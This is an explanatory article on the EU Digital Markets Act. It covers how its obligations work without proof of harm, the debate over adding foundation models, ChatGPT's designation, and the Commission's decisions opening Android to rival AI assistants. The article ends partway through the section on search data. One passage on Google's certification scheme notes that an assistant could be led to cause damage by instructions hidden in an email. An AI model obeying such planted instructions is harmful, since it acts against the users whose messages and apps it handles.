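# The Digital Markets Act's self-executing obligations and foundation model markets

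## How the DMA's obligations work without proof of harm (2017 to 2022)

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) regulates the conduct of the largest digital platforms. It applies to companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, has designated as gatekeepers, including Apple, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and TikTok's owner ByteDance. A gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of duties and bans for each service named in its designation, and the Commission does not have to show that a violation harmed competition. The EU adopted the law in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. The law's list of covered services does not include foundation models, the large AI models behind products like ChatGPT, and lawyers and regulators have since argued about whether and how it applies to these models.

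### What a regulator must prove under Article 102

Before the DMA, the EU's main rule against a powerful single firm was Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which still applies and prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. *Regulating Competition in Digital Platform Markets* (Akman, 2022) sets out the usual steps of a case. The Commission first defines the relevant market, meaning the products that customers treat as substitutes and the area where they buy them. It then shows that the firm is dominant in that market and that its conduct is an abuse. Showing abuse normally takes an effects analysis, which examines whether the conduct harms competition or is capable of harming it. Finally, the Commission considers any objective justification the firm offers, such as a technical need or efficiencies that benefit consumers.

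The Commission bears the burden of proving an infringement. The competition lawyer Thibault Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that very large market shares have long counted as evidence of dominance. Effects are harder to prove because, since the Intel judgment of 2017, the Commission has had to analyse any evidence a firm submits during the investigation that its conduct could not shut out rivals.

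The EU courts still disagree about how much analysis is enough. In March 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over its AdSense advertising contracts with publishers, but the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, later annulled the fine. In November 2026 Advocate General Kokott, whose opinions advise the higher Court of Justice but do not bind it, concluded that the General Court had been wrong to require contract-by-contract checks (Rijo, 2026, *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*). By then the dispute had continued for more than seven years after the fine, not counting the investigation.

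People usually cite Google Shopping to illustrate the delay. Google gave its own price-comparison service a prominent place in its search results and demoted rival services. The Commission opened proceedings in late 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion on 27 June 2017. The General Court largely dismissed Google's appeal in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine on 10 September 2024, almost fourteen years after proceedings opened. Akman warns that the case is not typical, because it included several rounds of failed settlement talks and two sets of formal charges. In one study that Akman cites, however, cases still took an average of five years from the first procedural step to the decision, before any appeal.

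Legislators were concerned with more than speed. The *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), known as ByteDance v Commission, summarised their reasoning. Article 102 applies only after the conduct has occurred and only to dominant firms, but a platform can control access to customers without being dominant under competition law. The DMA therefore has its own aims, contestability and fairness. Contestability is the ability of rivals to overcome barriers to entry and challenge a gatekeeper on merit. Fairness means preventing a gatekeeper from taking disproportionate advantage of the businesses that depend on it. The law pursues both "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects of the conduct" on a given market.

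### From thresholds to duties

The DMA covers ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, and online advertising services run by a company that offers any of the other nine. The Commission's 2020 proposal did not include browsers or virtual assistants. Akman records that a European Parliament committee added them, along with connected television, which is not in the final text.

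Under Article 3 of the DMA, a company must meet three requirements to be designated a gatekeeper. All three are vague, so each has numerical thresholds, and a company that reaches them is presumed to meet the requirement.

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
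| A core platform service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the foreseeable near future | The user figures above in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance. It can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, after a longer investigation. ByteDance filed its notification on 3 July 2023, and the Commission had designated it by 5 September.

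Whether a service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds can depend on how the Commission defines that service. Apple contested the Commission's decision to treat its app stores for different devices as a single service, but the General Court sided with the Commission in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The stores count together because they all connect developers with users. If they were counted separately, the smaller ones might not have met the thresholds.

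A company can rebut the presumption only by showing that it "exceptionally" fails the requirements despite meeting the figures, and it cannot rely on efficiencies. If its arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission may reject them without a market investigation.

ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper. It accepted that TikTok met every numerical threshold, with 125 million EU users in 2022, but argued that the service did not yet have an entrenched position. The Commission rejected its arguments without opening an investigation, and the General Court upheld the designation in July 2024. The court accepted that a company may rely on arguments not expressed in figures, since separating those from numerical evidence is often artificial, but it required the arguments to cast doubt on the presumption "with a high degree of plausibility".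 *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (Crofts, 2026) reports that, on appeal in May 2026, ByteDance contended that it only had to call its status into question, not disprove it.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal, in an opinion that covered only parts of it. He kept the plausibility standard but added, to companies' benefit, that the Commission must investigate once their arguments meet it, even though the text uses only the word "may". Schrepel, a critic of the law, sees this as the reverse of Article 102. The company carries the burden and must produce all its evidence with the notification, whereas a firm accused of abuse can still bring new evidence to court.

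Rebuttal sometimes works. Microsoft's Edge browser met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission left it off Microsoft's list of designated services after a market investigation. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged that decision in court and lost in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*).

Once the Commission has listed a service in a designation decision, the gatekeeper has six months to comply. The obligations are self-executing in that no further decision is necessary. The gatekeeper must also file a report on what it has done, because Article 8 requires the company to demonstrate compliance.

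### What Articles 5, 6 and 7 require

Article 5 both bans and requires certain conduct. A gatekeeper must not combine people's personal data across its services without their consent, and must not make them sign up for one designated service to use another. It must let businesses tell customers, free of charge, about cheaper offers elsewhere.

Article 6 also contains both prohibitions and requirements. A gatekeeper must not use non-public data from its business users to compete against them, and must not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies. It must let people uninstall apps and change default settings easily, give other providers free access to the operating-system features that its own services use, and share search data with rival search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Article 7 requires designated messaging services to exchange messages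 with other providers' services on request.

Many of these rules come straight from competition cases. Akman traces the data-combination ban to the German competition authority's Facebook decision, the rule on outside offers to the Apple App Store case, and the ranking rule to Google Shopping.

Some people call the bans a "blacklist" and the required conduct a "whitelist". The origin of these labels is unclear, and neither word appears in Articles 5 to 7, whose headings refer to obligations. "Whitelist" is also an odd term for compulsory conduct, since a whitelist normally names what is allowed. The labels do not match the division between Article 5 and Article 6 either.

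Articles 5 and 6 both bind directly and from the same day, but Article 8 treats them differently. For obligations under Articles 6 and 7, the Commission may adopt a specification decision, which spells out how one gatekeeper must comply. It has six months from opening proceedings to do so, and must send the company preliminary findings within three. A gatekeeper can ask for this process, and the Commission can decline. The obligation binds in the meantime, so the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 6 without first adopting a specification decision. It can specify an Article 5 obligation only in proceedings over circumvention.

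The Commission's 2020 proposal used "self-executing" for Article 5 alone, although the Article 6 duties were just as automatic, and Akman found no principle behind the split. Akman would reserve the term for duties that a company can carry out without consulting the regulator or judging what is fair. The draft's best examples of such duties, such as letting people uninstall software or take their data elsewhere, were all in Article 6.

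### Exits, circumvention and fines

The DMA gives gatekeepers few grounds for avoiding an obligation. Article 9 allows the Commission to suspend an obligation if compliance would endanger the economic viability of the gatekeeper's EU operations because of exceptional circumstances outside its control. Article 10 allows an exemption only on grounds of public health or public security. Some obligations also allow gatekeepers to protect the integrity of their systems. For example, a gatekeeper that must open its operating system to outside apps may take measures to protect the system, provided they are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. None of these provisions is a general efficiency defence, so a gatekeeper cannot avoid an obligation by showing that its conduct left consumers better off.

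Article 13 bans workarounds. A company may not split up a service to stay below the thresholds, undermine its obligations through contracts, technical design or manipulative interfaces, or give a worse service to people who exercise their rights.

Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if a gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Three non-compliance decisions in eight years count as systematic non-compliance, and if the gatekeeper has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission may impose structural remedies or a temporary ban on acquisitions. The first two fines, in April 2025, were far below the ceiling. The Commission fined Apple €500 million for its restrictions on outside offers and Meta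 €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either consent to data combination or pay.

### The same conduct under both laws

Suppose a search engine puts its own shopping service at the top of the results page and pushes competing services down, roughly as Google did. The law the Commission uses determines what it would have to prove.

| | Article 102 | Article 6(5) of the DMA |
|---|---|---|
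| Status of the company | Dominance in a properly defined market | The search engine is on the company's designation list |
| Conduct | Favouring its own service in a way that departs from normal competition | Ranking, indexing or crawling its own service more favourably than a similar one from another company |
| Effect on competition | Capable of shutting out rivals in actual market conditions | Nothing to prove |
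| Justification | The company can offer objective reasons or efficiencies | No efficiency defence; only the general exits |

If the rival services had kept all their traffic and shoppers had found what they wanted faster, the Article 102 case would probably fail, but the DMA case would be just as strong. Article 6(5) is a per se rule, which means the conduct itself is a breach whether or not it causes harm.

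Under the DMA, the Commission must still decide whether a box of shopping results is a separate service or part of search, which outside services are "similar", and whether the treatment was more favourable. Akman predicted this kind of difficulty. A regulator can check a positive duty by looking at what the company built, but to enforce a ban it must find out whether something happened, which starts to resemble a competition investigation. The record so far gives this some support. The Commission opened a DMA case on Google's ranking of its own services in March 2024, and it was still running in February 2026 (Schrepel and de Boiscuillé, 2026, *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*). The law's target of twelve months is much shorter than the Google Shopping case, but enforcement is still not automatic.

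### Is a flat ban worth its mistakes?

Any rule permits some harmful conduct and forbids some that is harmless or useful. The error-cost argument is about which of these errors is worse.

A rough calculation can compare a flat ban with case-by-case enforcement. Let *p* be the chance that a given practice is harmful, *H* the yearly damage if it is, and *B* the yearly benefit if it is not. A flat ban loses (1 − *p*) × *B* every year. Case-by-case enforcement that always reaches the right answer, but takes *T* years to do so, loses *p* × *H* × *T* in total. Over a long enough period, it loses less than the ban because its losses stop after *T* years.

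This changes when a market can tip, meaning that network effects, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others, can turn a small lead into control of nearly all the users. If the rivals are gone by year *T*, a correct judgment does not bring them back, and the harm continues at *p* × *H* a year. The ban is then the better rule whenever *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *B*. The case for per se rules therefore depends on the conduct usually being harmful and on the harm being hard to undo in that market.

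Both conditions are open to challenge. On the first, the Commission said it had chosen only practices with which it had "sufficient experience". Akman replied that, at the time, none of the Commission's infringement decisions against large platforms had survived appeals in both EU courts. The Google Shopping decision has since survived both appeals, which strengthens the case for the ranking rule in particular, but the other rules need their own evidence. Some of them have costs. If app developers can find customers on a platform and then sign contracts elsewhere, for example, they can use the platform's services without paying its fee. Akman objects that the Commission never weighed lost benefits of this kind and counted mainly the costs of compliance and enforcement.

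On the second condition, Akman observes that the DMA applies where gatekeepers already exist, which suggests those markets have already tipped. Preventing tipping would require rules for every firm in a market. This is a good point about search engines and operating systems themselves, but the ranking rule also protects neighbouring businesses such as price-comparison sites, where rivals may still be competing. The evidence on lock-in was thin. A support study for the proposal interviewed nine consumers, while Akman's survey of more than 11,000 platform users in ten countries found people using several competing services in every country. The survey weakens the claim that users are trapped, but it doesn't show that a new search engine could get started.

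Akman's other main objection is to the single list. A travel-booking site earns commission from hotels it has contracts with, while a search engine earns money from advertising and usually has no contract with the sites it ranks. Akman thinks it makes no sense to give them the same rules, and proposes a separate list for each kind of service, with a guiding principle at the top and a binding code of conduct for duties that need judgement. Akman credits Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's competition director-general, with the reply that separate lists would be too rigid when, say, a social network opened a marketplace. Akman answers that every list for which the company has a designation should apply. The final law kept the common list, although several duties apply only to the services they name.

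### The challenge to the law's legality

Schrepel and de Boiscuillé question whether the EU had the power to pass the DMA. The legislature relied on Article 114 of the Treaty, which allows measures that harmonise national rules for the internal market. They argue that the DMA is in substance competition law, and that Article 114 cannot support it.

Schrepel and de Boiscuillé's best evidence that the DMA overlaps with competition law is Apple. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.84 billion under Article 102 for stopping music-streaming apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the DMA for the same kind of restriction across the App Store. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé find similar overlaps in nearly every recent platform case. They also question the DMA's legal basis. The EU courts judge a law's legal basis by its main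 aim and content, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because its real aim was public health, not the internal market. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé think the DMA has the same defect. They say that only Germany had a comparable regime for large platforms before the DMA, and that national authorities have kept adding their own requirements.

There are several replies to the objection to the DMA's legal basis, some of which its critics discuss. An internal-market law may also pursue other aims, and the courts give the legislature wide discretion. A plausible risk of divergent national laws can be enough to justify such a law, and Belgium and Greece were also working on measures that affected large platforms. In ByteDance, the General Court described both the fragmentation that the legislature feared and an objective different from that of competition law. It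 did not decide whether the legal basis was valid, because ByteDance had not challenged it.

The DMA's lack of an effects analysis changes which conduct is illegal, as the shopping example shows, so the claim that the two regimes are interchangeable also goes too far. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé treat this as a difference of procedure. Their objection to the DMA's legal basis remains, because a law that forbids more than Article 102 does could still be competition law. Their strongest argument is that the Treaties contain no express power to create a second competition regime with a lighter burden of proof. The two-month deadline for a direct action against the DMA has long passed, so a court could only consider the question indirectly, for example in a gatekeeper's appeal against a fine.

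## Should foundation models be added to the list? (2023 to 2026)

The DMA regulates services rather than technologies, and its ten categories include neither "foundation model" nor "generative AI". It can still apply to many AI products because they also fit a listed category, for example as a search engine or part of an operating system. But if an AI product fits no category, its maker can grow very large without the DMA applying to it.

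### Three ways to sell a model

A gatekeeper can build a model into a service that the Commission has already designated. Google does this with AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, so its obligations for search also cover that feature. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, the question is whether the AI is an integral part of the designated service or a distinct service. Under the DMA's Annex, a company must treat two services as distinct if people use them for different purposes, even when it offers them together. A chatbot inside a search page might therefore need its own designation.

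A company can also offer a standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT. A chatbot could fall under two existing categories, search engines and virtual assistants, because the definitions the European Union adopted in 2022 are broad. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, and its results can take any form, including "a direct answer". A chatbot that searches the web fits this definition fairly well. A virtual assistant is software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a hotel through an outside app fits that definition, but one that only writes from what it learned in training fits neither.

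Finally, a company can sell access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers use the model from their own software. The closest category is cloud computing, since the model runs on the provider's servers, but the fit is poor. The Annex counts a cloud provider's business users as those that offer cloud services hosted on its infrastructure, and a firm that adds a model to its accounting app is not obviously doing that. A gatekeeper must also be an important gateway between businesses and their customers, but this firm reaches its customers through its own app and buys the model as one of the app's inputs.

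### The 2023 case for a new category

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023) proposed adding generative AI to the list in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*. They accepted that the DMA would apply to a gatekeeper that put AI into a designated service, but not to the same company's standalone AI platform. They regarded OpenAI's API as a standalone AI platform because other organisations were building products on it and offering them to the public.

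They expected three advantages to produce gatekeepers. The first was computing power. Adapting an existing model was getting cheaper, but few organisations could still afford to train a leading one. The second was an early start. The first developers could attach conditions to their models even if they released them openly, as the Commission had found Google doing with Android. The third was data and integration. Large companies already held data from older products, users' feedback would improve a popular chatbot, and people who did their work in one company's connected tools would find it hard to leave.

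Yasar and colleagues also checked which obligations would suit a model provider. Article 6(2) would stop it from using its API customers' data to compete against them. Article 5(7) would stop it from making them use its payment or identification service, and Article 5(8) from making them sign up for another of its core platform services. As an early example of unfair conduct, they cited a report that Microsoft had threatened to cut off at least two customers of its search index that were using the index's data to build AI tools.

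The obligations fit some plausible abuses, but the evidence about gatekeepers is weak. Most of it concerns how hard it is to build a leading model. The DMA applies to services that businesses depend on to reach their customers, and in 2023 there was little evidence about whether they depended on foundation models in this way.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave a more developed economic argument for expecting one producer or a handful at the frontier, with intense competition among the models behind it. If training a model costs *F* and answering each request costs *c*, one firm that answers *q* requests spends *F* + *cq*, while two firms that each train a model and share the same requests spend 2*F* + *cq*. When *F* is very large and *c* is small, a single supplier is far cheaper, a condition economists call a natural monopoly. Vipra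 and Korinek added that data, computing power and skilled staff are scarce, and that early leaders have an advantage.

They wanted competition authorities to stop leading producers from extending their power into the products built on their models. They also thought that those producers might need regulation like a public utility's, with standards for quality, access and possibly prices. The DMA does only part of this, so their argument supports regulation of some kind more than it supports a new entry on the DMA's list. (The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. Vipra and Korinek reported no funding from interested companies.)

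### How the predictions look in late 2026

No firm has a monopoly at the frontier. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Even if one supplier could serve the market at the lowest cost, which is what makes a market a natural monopoly, investors can still fund a second or a third, and they have. But these are the same three companies that Vipra and Korinek named as the leading commercial developers in 2023. Their prediction of a small group has held up, and the early-mover argument has held up to some extent.

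A developer who dislikes one supplier's terms can therefore go to one of the other two. Even in 2023, developers had cheaper substitutes. Vipra and Korinek described a competitive market that year for models behind the frontier, including open-source models such as Meta's Llama 2, which was free for commercial use. The open-source models tended to be less capable than the best commercial ones.

This choice of suppliers is evidence against treating API access as a gateway, but much weaker evidence against treating assistants as one. A company whose rivals have models of similar quality could still control access to customers if people stay with its assistant because it holds their history and connected apps and they are used to it.

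### The objections from ICLE

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank whose funders have included Google, objected in its submission to the Commission's review that AI is not one service. Chips, cloud computing, data preparation, training and applications are different businesses with different customers, and a tool that reads X-rays doesn't compete with one that predicts how proteins fold. A category called "AI" would therefore not help the Commission assess market power.

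That is right, but few people have asked for such a category. Yasar and colleagues wanted to list generative AI services, a much narrower group. ICLE also considered that option and called it premature. It argued that nobody yet knows what the main kinds of AI service will be, so fixed rules would apply to whichever products are successful now and discourage their makers from trying other designs. It preferred case-by-case competition law, in which the authority first identifies the customers and what they could use instead.

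The concern about freezing designs is the more serious one. Adding a category would not bind anyone by itself, since the Commission would still have to designate a company, and small developers would stay outside the law. But a designated company could not defend a breach on efficiency grounds, even if, for example, it had combined an assistant with a browser and users liked the result. The error-cost calculation in the previous section also favours caution, because regulators have few decided cases on AI assistants from which to judge how often the conduct is harmful or how hard the harm is to undo.

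ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* (2026) argues that network effects are weaker for foundation models than for platforms, because someone who asks a model a question gains little directly from its other users. ICLE also thinks the success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that the established platforms could not simply extend their power to AI. It concludes that new AI services may need their own framework rather than being added to the DMA's list.

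Some of ICLE's argument is open to question. ICLE described Amazon as largely staying out of foundation models, but Amazon had announced its own Nova models in December 2024. The newcomers are not fully independent either. ICLE itself cites an April 2026 news report that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. The point about network effects is weaker for an assistant that hosts outside apps, because more users attract more app developers, whose apps attract more users, as in an app store. ICLE itself describes ChatGPT as becoming a place to shop.

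The success of newcomers shows that AI was open to entry when they arrived, but not whether the next newcomer could displace them. ICLE partly concedes this, writing that "the DMA's own logic supports its extension to new AI players", because competition law may act only after a company has secured its position. ICLE disagrees with supporters of a new category mostly about timing.

### What the Commission heard and what it decided

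The Commission opened a general consultation on the DMA in July 2025 and a separate eleven-question survey on AI in August. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the general consultation drew 290 responses, the AI survey 97 and a call for evidence 62. Businesses and trade associations made up just over half of the AI respondents. Only two gatekeepers answered that survey directly, but about 35% of respondents declared a link to one, which could be funding or an ordinary software licence.

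Respondents to the AI survey disagreed about the law, and the Commission did not publish a count for each side. Many wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, especially those on access to operating systems and search data. Many others wanted the law changed to add a category for AI models and chatbots, or to name AI in the definition of search engines. Some wanted gatekeepers to share model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and chatbot histories, or to license publishers' content on fair terms. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, said that the market was young and competitive and that the Commission should hold back. In the general consultation, some respondents also complained that a test based on three years of user numbers is too slow for AI.

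On 28 April 2026 the European Commission declined to propose any amendment to the DMA. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) called the DMA "fit for purpose". The obligations had applied to the first gatekeepers only since March 2024, which the Commission thought was too short a time to judge their effects. It also said it could deal with many complaints under the existing rules, and with some of the others under competition law. The next review is due in 2029.

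"Too early" is a good reason to leave the existing obligations alone but a weaker one for leaving the list alone, since more experience with app stores will not show whether chatbots have become gateways. In *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, Kirkwood (2026) describes the Commission as cautious and reports a criticism by Aline Blankertz of the campaign group Rebalance Now that the review did not mention US pressure to weaken enforcement. Kirkwood gives no evidence that this pressure determined the Commission's decision on AI.

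The Commission said it would assess whether it should designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category that has been in the law since 2022 but has no designations. No company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. The Commission also said it would consider whether to investigate adding AI services as a new category.

### The routes for extending the law

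The Commission can do some of this alone, but it cannot add a category.

| Route | What it requires | Can it reach a service outside the ten categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Designation in an existing category | User figures above the thresholds for three years, or a market investigation with a target of 12 months | No |
| Lighter regime for emerging gatekeepers, Article 17(4) | A market investigation, and a finding that the company will foreseeably have an entrenched position | No |
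| Delegated act, Article 12 | A market investigation under Article 19, then no objection from Parliament or the Council | No, it can only update obligations |
| New legislation | A Commission proposal that Parliament and the Council adopt | Yes |

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Article 12 allows only certain kinds of change. For example, the Commission could extend an existing search engine duty to virtual assistants, or a data-sharing duty to another type of data. Under Article 3, it can also update the Annex's methods for counting users, which could matter a good deal for AI.

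The lighter regime partly addresses ICLE's objection about freezing the market. The Commission would choose from a short list of obligations and impose only those needed to stop the company from entrenching itself unfairly. The list includes free communication of outside offers, access to operating-system features and users' right to take their data elsewhere. It omits the bans on combining personal data and on favouring one's own services in rankings. As of April 2026, the Commission had never used this regime. It also covers only companies that provide one of the ten listed services, so it could not apply to a model that fits none of those categories.

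A new category added by legislation might take about four years to bind anyone. An Article 19 investigation has a target of 18 months, and the DMA itself took 21 months from proposal to adoption. Designation would then take more time, and gatekeepers would have six months to comply. The Commission could save some of that time by proposing a change directly after a review, as Article 53 allows.

### ChatGPT as a test case

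On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rather than the Digital Markets Act. The DSA deals with illegal content and with risks to the public, such as harm to elections or children. Its only size test is whether a service has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The company must now assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

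ChatGPT's DSA designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, which would take a separate decision under the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think such a decision "no longer looks far-fetched" but consider the DMA's test more demanding than the DSA's. The designation would help the Commission with one part of that test. Both laws define a search engine in nearly the same words, so the Commission would struggle to say that ChatGPT search is one under the DSA but not under the DMA. The designation helps less with the virtual assistant category because, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, it does not cover most ChatGPT conversations.

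The DMA's own test looks like this:

| Threshold | ChatGPT as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Met on market value; EU turnover unknown | The same |
| 45 million monthly end users in the EU | About 159.1 million, so very probably met | Total unknown, but probably higher |
| 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Number unknown, but very probably met | Number unknown |
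| Both user figures in each of the last three financial years | Yearly figures unknown; probably not met | Yearly figures unknown; probably not met |

Investors have valued OpenAI at well over €75 billion since 2024, so it meets the DMA's size threshold. The 159.1 million figure follows the DSA's method, which uses a six-month average, while the DMA uses an average over most of a financial year. But the figure is three and a half times the DMA's threshold, so the difference in method is unlikely to matter.

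The Annex counts different business users for search engines and virtual assistants. For a search engine, it counts businesses whose websites are in the index, and any general index of the web would contain far more than the threshold of 10,000 from the EU. For a virtual assistant, it counts developers who offer an app for the assistant or make their existing software work through it. A company that uses OpenAI's model inside its own product doesn't count, because its customers never go through ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT only in October 2025, so the number of EU developers could be well short of 10,000. The end-user threshold is easier to meet, because the Annex counts anyone who engaged with the assistant "in any way" during the month, whether or not they searched the web.

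Time is the main obstacle in both columns. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search at the end of October 2024, so 2024 is unlikely to count as a qualifying year. The first possible three-year run would then be 2025 to 2027, so the presumption could not arise before 2028.

The Commission could act sooner by opening a market investigation and designating ChatGPT on other evidence, such as how hard it is for users to switch and how much businesses rely on it to reach customers. It would then have to prove what it could presume if ChatGPT met the thresholds. Even if it succeeded, the designation would cover ChatGPT as a search engine or an assistant, and OpenAI's sale of model access to developers would remain outside the DMA.

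## How existing obligations reach AI assistants, search data and model training (2024 to 2026)

The DMA already applies to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, and most of the activity so far has concerned Google. Google's duties for Android and Google Search became binding on 7 March 2024. On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened two specification proceedings, which formalised talks already under way, according to its *Commission opens proceedings to assist Google in complying with interoperability* (2026).

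The European Commission adopted both decisions on 16 July 2026. The measures are legally binding, although the title of its press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), refers to guidance. They are not findings that Google broke the law, and they carry no fines.

### Opening Android to other assistants

The Android decision concerns Article 6(7), the duty to open operating-system features to other companies. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. These users could already install assistants other than Google's Gemini, but Android reserved many of the useful features almost entirely for Gemini. The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android groups by function.

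| Function | Features | What a rival assistant will be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle; always-on wake word | Start from any screen, or by voice with the screen off |
| Context | Central access to app data stored on the device; context-aware intelligence; ambient data | Search across apps, suggest things unprompted, and use the live microphone, camera and screen |
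| Actions | Structured integration with apps; screen automation; system integration | Carry out tasks inside apps and change phone settings |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; background execution | Run quickly, offline, or while the user does something else |

If someone who is cooking asks an assistant to order "the usual" from a restaurant, the assistant has to hear its wake word, find out what the usual order is, and place it in a delivery app. It also needs permission to keep working in the background. It can place the order through structured integration, where the app's developer offers defined tasks, such as "send a message", that an assistant can call directly. Alternatively, it can use screen automation, opening the app in a separate virtual window and imitating a person's taps. An assistant without the features needed for every step can't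 finish the job, so access to only some of them would be much less useful.

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and it can't require users to make a rival their default assistant first. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time. Users decide which assistants get access.

The Commission's final list has 11 features, but some commentators give a different number. The competition law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez counted 12 in a post on *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a blog run by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. She treats integration with Google's own services as a separate feature that survived from the Commission's draft of April 2026, which had 13. The Commission's final list puts access to apps such as Gmail and Maps under structured integration.

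The main deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027.

### Google as the certifier of its rivals

Google may require certification before an assistant uses five of the features: central access to app data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and system integration. These include every feature for taking actions. Rivals won't need certification for wake words or on-device models. They won't need it for live data from the microphone, camera and screen either, but the user must consent.

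The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and can concern only privacy, security and system integrity. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants.

Ribera Martínez argues that this gives Google back a discretion that the Commission had refused to Apple. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could harm users, but the decision sets no clear standard for that evidence. Some criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder to check than whether a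 software interface works.

The Apple specification decision of 19 March 2025 dealt with access to iPhone features for connected devices such as headphones and smartwatches. The Commission ruled that Apple could not choose which companies or uses would benefit from Article 6(7). It reasoned that examining each company individually would bring back the case-by-case assessment of competitive effects that "the legislator explicitly rejected". It also held that a gatekeeper could protect the integrity of its system but could not refuse access merely because it did not trust others. Apple challenged the decision at the General Court in 2025.

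One reply is that AI agents pose different risks from headphones. An assistant that reads messages and acts in other apps can do damage if it follows instructions someone has hidden in an email. Ribera Martínez thinks the Commission probably had this difference in mind, but considers the result inconsistent with the Commission's earlier reading of the law, which treated security and user privacy as separate from integrity.

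The risk justifies some screening, but it does not explain why Google should have so much control over it, since Gemini has the same weaknesses and competes with the companies that apply. Still, the certification scheme is not a return to effects analysis, because Google can't keep a rival out by showing that competition is healthy without it, and a rival does not have to prove that exclusion would harm competition. Google has discretion over whether an assistant is safe enough, and much will depend on the terms it publishes in 2027.

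Supervision will also be harder than under the draft. In several places the Commission replaced a duty to open a particular programming interface with a duty to provide an equivalent result, so it will have to test whether rivals' assistants work as well as Gemini. Google also no longer has to publish as many of its progress reports, so rivals will have less information to support a complaint.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports Google's claims that Android is already open and that the order would "weaken vital security protections". By 29 September 2026, Google had challenged both July decisions at the General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also asked the court for interim measures, but the reason it gave concerned only the search data, according to The News International's *Google challenges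 EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google must keep preparing to comply unless the court suspends the decisions.

### What Google offered to share, and what it must share now

Article 6(11) requires Google to share data on what people search for, which results they see, how those results rank and what they click on. Google must anonymise users' personal data first. It opened a licensing programme on 6 March 2024, one day before the duty became binding.

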